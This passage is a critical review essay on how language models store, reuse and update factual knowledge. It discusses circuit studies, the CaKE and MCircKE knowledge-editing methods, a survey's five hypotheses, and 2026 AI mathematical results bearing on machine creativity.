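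Yao and colleagues tested whether models reuse circuits by measuring how much of each single-hop circuit also appears in the multi-hop circuit. The multi-hop circuit contained 83.33 percent of the nodes and 63.20 percent of the edges from the first-hop circuit, and 70.27 percent of the nodes and 45.27 percent of the edges from the second. They report no chance baseline. If the multi-hop circuit contained half of the model's nodes, then on average half of a random set of nodes would also appear in it. The edge figures are more informative because random edges would almost never coincide in circuits as sparse as those for single relations.

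Even an overlap far above chance might reflect parts that the model needs for any factual question. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 circuits for different multi-hop questions in GPT-2 Large and found that they overlapped much more than random sets of the same size. A better baseline would therefore be the overlap between a multi-hop circuit and the circuit for an unrelated fact.

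Yao and colleagues also tested facts about superheroes and the people behind them in both directions. The circuits for the two directions shared about 70 percent of their nodes and used the same mover heads. They chose only facts that the model could recall both ways, so the result doesn't explain the reversal curse.

### CaKE as a practical test

If circuits explain why edits fail, they should also help researchers make better ones. Members of the same group tried this with larger models. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, describe how a model answers "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" in three stages:

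1. Early layers work out the linking entity, France, at the last word of the phrase that describes it.
2. Middle layers carry "France" and the second relation, "official currency", to the last word of the prompt.
3. Later layers combine the two and produce the answer.

To test this, they replaced the representation of France at the last position with that of China and checked whether the answer became "Renminbi". Such swaps worked in 85.35 percent of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97.29 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Swapping the relation, for example "official currency" for "capital", worked in only about 56 percent of cases in both models. The results therefore support the account better for entities than for relations.

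Zhao and colleagues restored single attention heads in GPT-2 Large on 100 corrupted prompts. The heads that mainly helped recover the linking entity had a median layer of 23, while those that mainly helped with the final answer had a median layer of 31. This agrees with the proposed order, in which the model recovers the linking entity before the answer, but the stages overlap, since 31 of the 54 heads with a clear effect contributed to both.

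Yao, Fang and colleagues then studied questions that a model gets wrong although it has stored both facts. In some cases, the model never combines the second fact with any first step. In Llama, they detected the linking entity at the last position in 17.7 percent of these cases, compared with 67.8 percent of correct answers. In other cases, the model can use the second fact in some questions but not in this one. They detected the entity in 59.8 percent of these, so they suspect that its signal is too weak. Copying the entity to the last position usually helped more with the first kind of failure, and strengthening the signal helped more with the second. The weak-signal explanation is less certain because, in Qwen, they detected the entity more often in the second kind of failure (63.7 percent) than in correct answers (52.9 percent).

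The account also implies that ROME, which changes an early layer, should do worse when the new fact belongs to the second step, because the model handles that step later. WISE, which changes late layers, should do worse when the new fact belongs to the first step. The results matched both predictions. In Llama, ROME scored 16.7 percent when the new fact came first and 7.8 percent when it came second, while WISE scored 49.9 and 67.4 percent.

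CaKE is a way of choosing training data. For each new fact, a language model writes plain statements of the fact and short exercises that require using it. If the new fact is that a person is a citizen of Japan, one exercise describes three people in different coloured clothes and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. Another says which page of a book covers each country and asks for the page about this person's country. The clothing exercise is meant to place the fact in later layers, and the book exercise is meant to make the model use the fact in a further step. The researchers then train the model being edited on this data, applying LoRA to the MLPs of all layers. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights.

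On MQuAKE-CF, a test with questions of two to four steps about edited facts, CaKE reached 57.3 percent with Llama 3 8B. LoRA trained on the bare facts reached 27.6 percent, and ROME reached 17.6. Part of the gain over LoRA came from learning the facts better, since CaKE answered 90.6 percent of the single steps correctly and LoRA 66.0. In the 70B model, CaKE and LoRA both answered about 93 percent of the single steps, so CaKE's smaller lead there on the full questions, 65.4 percent to 53.2, is a better measure of how much the exercises help the model use what it has learned.

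The size of the advantage also varies between studies. On a later version of the test with Qwen2.5 7B, Yao, Fang and colleagues report 63.1 percent for CaKE and 8.8 for ROME. Zhao and colleagues report 35.4 for CaKE and 39.0 for ROME. One difference between the studies is that Yao, Fang and colleagues used a version of Qwen trained to follow instructions.

CaKE's success would support the circuit account only if exercises designed from the circuits worked better than other exercises, and the CaKE paper doesn't compare the two. Someone who wanted a model to use a fact, and not just repeat it, might write similar exercises without studying circuits. A fair control would use the same number of exercises and paraphrases, written without regard to the three stages.

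Zhao and colleagues come closer to separating the two explanations. Their own method, MCircKE, finds a circuit for the multi-hop question and trains only the parts of the model inside it. They ran it with and without CaKE's data, which allows the following comparison of multi-hop accuracy in percent:

| Model | Parts trained | Bare fact | With CaKE's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Not limited to a circuit | 24.1 (LoRA) | 35.0 (CaKE) |
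| GPT-2 Large | Circuit only | 50.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | Not limited to a circuit | 25.6 (LoRA) | 40.5 (CaKE) |
| GPT-2 XL | Circuit only | 49.0 | 49.4 |

The exercises helped when training was not limited to a circuit, but made little difference when it was. This suggests that CaKE's gains come from its data, and that circuits are more useful for choosing which parts of the model to change. In a separate test on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, training the circuit gave 67.7 percent, against 39.3 for the whole model, 26.0 for the MLPs alone and 15.1 for random edges. *ACE* (2025), which describes another multi-hop editing method, also found that the choice of layers matters. Leaving out its two most important "value" layers lowered performance by 40 percent.

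However, MCircKE uses information that the other methods lack. It finds each circuit from a prompt that already chains the facts together, which shows in advance what kind of question the edit will have to support. A stricter test would use one question to find the circuit, then evaluate the edit on different questions that depend on the same new fact.

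## What the survey concludes from the literature

The circuit experiments cover a few small models and a narrow range of prompts. Wang and colleagues review them alongside much of the literature up to mid-2024 and summarize the findings in five hypotheses about how models store, use and update knowledge. Some of the hypotheses have far better support than others.

### A test for knowledge

Wang and colleagues use a behavioural definition of knowledge that amounts to a fill-in-the-blank test. A model masters a fact if it gives an acceptable answer when shown a record of that fact with the key part removed. For "The president of the United States in 2024 is", acceptable answers would include "Biden" and "Joe Biden". The record can also be a question, an image or a recording.

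Under this rule, a correct answer counts as mastery, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. A model could also pass by guessing a common answer. The test doesn't measure whether the model can answer a reworded question or use the fact in a longer argument.

Wang and colleagues similarly assume that a set of model components represents a fact if it yields the right answer under some method of analysis. Several different circuits could pass this test for the same fact, so passing it doesn't show that the fact is stored only in that circuit.

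### The five hypotheses

The survey has two axes. The first is how a model uses knowledge at one moment. It has three levels, adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1950s scheme for classifying educational goals. In memorization, the model recalls what it saw in training. In comprehension and application, it uses that knowledge on new problems. In creation, it produces something novel and valuable. Bloom's scheme treats analysis and evaluation as separate skills, but Wang and colleagues include both in creation because they find them hard to separate. The second axis is how knowledge changes over time, either in one model or in a group of models that exchange messages.

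One of two hypotheses about memorization, the modular region hypothesis, is that particular parts of the model hold knowledge. The evidence includes key-value memories, knowledge neurons, a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that can produce "a" or "an", neurons tied to individual languages, and attention heads that carry facts and biases. These experiments mostly show that a part affects an answer, and Hase and colleagues' editing results suggest that this is weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

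According to the connection hypothesis, knowledge lies in how a model's components work together. This hypothesis also has experimental support, mainly from Geva and colleagues' three-step account of recall and the circuits that several groups have found for particular tasks. But Wang and colleagues cite only their own group's circuits paper for the broad claim that circuits contain linguistic, commonsense, factual and biased knowledge. They also repeat that paper's suggestion that circuits can outperform the full model by leaving out noise, for which the evidence is weak. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later survey by a different group, draws the same contrast between isolated components and connections. It also cites the circuits paper for the second view, so it shows that other researchers have adopted the distinction but isn't independent evidence for it.

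The reuse hypothesis, which concerns comprehension and application, is that models use some of the same components for different tasks. The survey cites retrieval heads, which appear in four model families and help with both long texts and step-by-step reasoning. It also cites a study in which GPT-2 used much of the same circuit for two seemingly different tasks, and the circuits paper's results on multi-hop questions. This evidence is also experimental, but the hypothesis is easy to satisfy, because a model with a few hundred heads and MLPs can hardly perform two language tasks without sharing some of them.

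The extrapolation hypothesis, which is about how models create, rests mostly on analogy. Wang and colleagues argue that some knowledge is continuous, so no set of separate data points can fully express it, and that models create by filling the gaps between the points they have seen. They attribute this to "plasticity", meaning that activations and connections between neurons change with the input. The idea comes from research on human creativity, and the works they cite for it include a study of the brains of expert video game players. They cite no experiment that traces a new idea to such a process inside a language model.

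The dynamic intelligence hypothesis, which covers the second axis, is that conflict and integration coexist as knowledge evolves. For single models, the survey cites work in which false training text also damaged related knowledge, and in which models memorized frequent facts at the expense of rare ones. For groups, it cites models that adopted the majority's wrong answer and groups that did better than their members through debate. Many of these findings are experimental, but the hypothesis that connects them draws on human development and social learning. It is also too broad to test, since almost any change in a model's knowledge involves some conflict or integration.

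### How circuits change during learning

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, gives a more specific account of how one model's knowledge changes. The team wrote short biographies of 50,000 people, giving each a birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. A fifth of the people had the names of real celebrities and the rest had invented names, but all the details were fictional. Each person appeared between 1 and 27 times in the training text.

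They continued the pre-training of GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on these biographies and searched for circuits at successive checkpoints. Instead of ACDC, they used EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of every edge without removing them one by one. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

S(e) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ.

The first factor is how much u's output changes when a prompt about another person replaces the original. The second is how strongly the loss L responds to changes at v, averaged over m = 5 steps between the two prompts' embeddings, z′ and z. Ou and colleagues kept the highest-scoring edges: 8,000 in GPT-2 Small, 20,000 in GPT-2 Medium and 50,000 in each of the other two models.

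Throughout training, both the circuits and the full models recalled new facts about celebrities better than new facts about invented people. Ou and colleagues conclude that models learn new facts more efficiently when they relate to existing knowledge. But the invented names combined first, middle and last names from shared lists, so they may just have been harder for the models to tell apart. The result also seems to count against the survey's conjecture that new facts are harder to learn when they conflict with old information, because some of the fictional details about celebrities presumably contradicted what the models had learned before, unless these small models had learned little about them.

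To follow the structure of the circuits, Ou and colleagues computed an entropy,

H(C) = −Σ P(e) log P(e),

where P(e) is an edge's share of the total importance. The entropy falls as a few edges become dominant. It fell quickly at first and then more slowly, with the turn at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the two larger models. Ou and colleagues interpret this as a shift from forming a circuit to optimizing it.

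They then took the edges of circuits from before and after the shift and tested each set throughout GPT-2 Small's training. All the sets improved only after the formation phase, but those with the post-shift structure ended up 54 percent better on average. This suggests the structure matters, although the comparison partly favours the later circuits, because the search had chosen them for weights closer to the final ones. A fairer test would also compare circuits from equally distant checkpoints on the same side of the shift.

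The third finding is that circuits develop from deep layers to shallow ones. During formation, mover heads became more common and relation heads less common in the middle and deep layers, which also gained active edges. Later, the structure stayed stable while recall kept improving. Ou and colleagues infer that the deep layers first learn to extract an attribute, and the lower layers then enrich what they store about the person. The evidence for the change in the deep layers is more direct. They didn't test the role of the lower layers by freezing or replacing them, and the continued improvement could also come from changes inside the deeper components.

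A smaller experiment in the appendix is relevant to the connection hypothesis. Circuits found with rare facts worked about as well on common facts as circuits found with common facts did, but circuits found with common facts did poorly on rare ones. So the same connections can serve both kinds of fact, and performance seems to depend on how well the components represent each one. This fits the view that the connections provide a shared route for retrieval, while the parameters inside the components hold much of the content.

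The models had at most 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on templated text rather than ordinary prose. In another test, on GPT-2 Small, training on a different set of biographies changed more than 60 percent of the circuit's edges. Mixing some of the original text into the new training data reduced forgetting.

### Is fragile knowledge a data problem?

Wang and colleagues describe learned knowledge as fragile because models hallucinate, contradict themselves when a question is reworded, and fail to reason with facts they have memorized. They suggest that the main cause is improper training data. Their best evidence is a study by Zhu and Li (2023), in which models memorized facts but couldn't produce them on request unless the training text had presented them in varied ways. They also cite causes inside the model, such as missing mover heads. The two explanations are compatible, since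 poor data could be why a model never develops these heads, but the survey doesn't establish that link.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these two kinds of learning, which usually happen together. In their main experiment, they trained two copies of Pythia-410M on the capitals of fictional countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B", while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then received identical training on new capitals, all written as statements.

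When prompted in statement form, the two copies recalled 99.5 and 99.7 percent of the new capitals. When the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen, the first copy recalled none and the second recalled 97.7 percent. Training the first copy four times as long made no difference. The first copy would therefore pass or fail the survey's test depending on how the blank is presented.

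These results support the claim that data matters, but they change what "improper" data means. The new facts did not need to appear in several forms, because the model could learn the forms from other facts. Those other facts could be false. Recall in the list form still reached 63.9 percent after earlier training on wrong capitals. The benefit had limits, since the copy trained on five forms recalled only 16.5 percent for "X's capital is".

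Jang and colleagues traced much of the difference to the model's internal state just before the answer. In the first copy, they replaced this state in the list prompt with the one from the statement prompt, which raised recall from 0 to 96.3 percent. The model had stored the facts but failed to retrieve them. In another experiment, they shifted this state only during training and left the training sentences unchanged. Recall in a form the model had never seen rose from 2.4 to 94.3 percent, so better text is not the only possible remedy. But the largest model in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had only 1.5 billion parameters and could already recall 60.3 percent of the capitals in list form without help.

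### Can models create knowledge?

Wang and colleagues argue that current models are "nearly incapable of creation" because of their architecture. They reason that random variation can supply novelty, but creating something valuable also requires selection. A transformer generates one token after another, and nothing in the architecture accepts or rejects a token after it is generated. Hallucinations show that a model can't rely on each token being good. They add that transformers struggle with long texts and that attention may narrow the range of likely continuations.

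The premise about single tokens is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A model that writes out its reasoning can try an idea, find a flaw and start again before answering. People can also run it many times and keep only the outputs that pass a check. The survey itself lists new proteins, molecules and code among the things models create.

Mathematical results from 2026 contradict the conclusion. In May, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine called the proof innovative and the first historically significant one from an AI model, though human mathematicians improved on it within weeks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted that the model's written reasoning shows how it reached the result.

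In October, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Earlier attempts relied on two known constructions, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and stalled. The AI discovered a new code based on trees that avoids their limitations, as the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz explains in a talk that Aaronson shared in November (*More podcasts, conversations, talks*, 2026).

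Proving a major conjecture with a new construction is both novel and valuable, so it meets the survey's definition of creation. It also reaches the higher of the survey's two levels of creation, where a model produces new rules, such as theorems, rather than new items that follow known rules. Some of the 372 results had no Lean certificate. Even if Lean supplied the selection from outside for the rest, that would show that a model can create without a built-in filter.

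The proofs don't show how a model creates, so they don't test the extrapolation hypothesis. It is unclear what filling gaps between data points would mean for a new kind of code. The proofs also don't address the survey's separate criticism that models' creations are often worse than people's, and in fields such as fiction, quality is a matter of taste as well as correctness.

### Dark knowledge

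Wang and colleagues use "dark knowledge" for what humans, machines or both do not know, and distinguish three cases:

- Machines know something that humans don't, such as patterns in genetic data too large for people to work through.
- Humans know something that machines don't. The examples are feelings such as hunger and loneliness, whose causes may be too entangled to model precisely.
- Neither knows, as with the origin of the universe.

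The survey hypothesizes that dark knowledge will persist for a long time, even if models can learn from every kind of data and interact with the world. As stated, this is almost impossible to disprove, because a single unanswered question would keep it true. A testable version would specify particular gaps and how long they should last.

The Unique Games proof shows how quickly knowledge can move between the cases. Nobody knew the answer until an AI found a proof, and on 7 October Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood it. By 10 November, Moshkovitz had given a three-hour talk on the proof's structure, though she did not reach the soundness analysis. By then Aaronson had also reported that experts were preparing clearer versions. Some dark knowledge may always exist, but this example gives no reason to think that machine discoveries must stay hidden from people.

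In the second case, a model that correctly completes sentences about loneliness has mastered that knowledge by the survey's own test. If the claim is that a model can't know what loneliness feels like, it needs a different definition of knowledge, and the model's sentence completions could neither support nor refute it.

### Other architectures and larger models

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other hypotheses are possible and that their own need more testing. Their survey does not cover knowledge of space, time and events. They also note that researchers had not yet studied models with more than 100 billion parameters, so it was unknown whether the same mechanisms operate at that scale.

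Later studies, including those by Hochman and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues, have examined larger models than the small ones in the circuits paper. But these two used different methods and didn't repeat the original circuit experiments, so they can't show whether those circuits look the same in larger models.

An appendix to the survey reports similar mechanisms in Mamba, a language model without standard attention, and in vision models. Wang and colleagues speculate that artificial and biological networks tend towards shared mechanisms. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found differences even among ordinary transformers when they compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek had trained further.

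Using causal tracing, Choe and colleagues found that early MLPs mattered most at the subject's last token in most GPT and LLaMA models, as Meng and colleagues had reported. In the Qwen models, early attention layers also had large effects. This seemed to conflict with a second test, in which they restored the subject's state but kept one module's output at its damaged value. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most influential attention layer accounted for only 8 percent of the recovery, compared with 84 percent for the most influential MLP. They suggest that information can take other routes around a single attention layer.

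They therefore blocked five consecutive layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens for a subject were related to it. In most Qwen models, blocking early attention now greatly reduced that count. Choe and colleagues conclude that attention contributes more than MLPs to recall in these models. The second test still found a large role for MLPs, so the safer conclusion is that Qwen relies on both. The pattern also doesn't match model families exactly, because LLaMA 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the blocking test too, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

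Choe and colleagues recommend that editing methods for Qwen target attention more than the MLPs that ROME changes, but they didn't test such edits. Hase and colleagues found a mismatch between tracing and editing, which is a reason to test the recommendation before following it.
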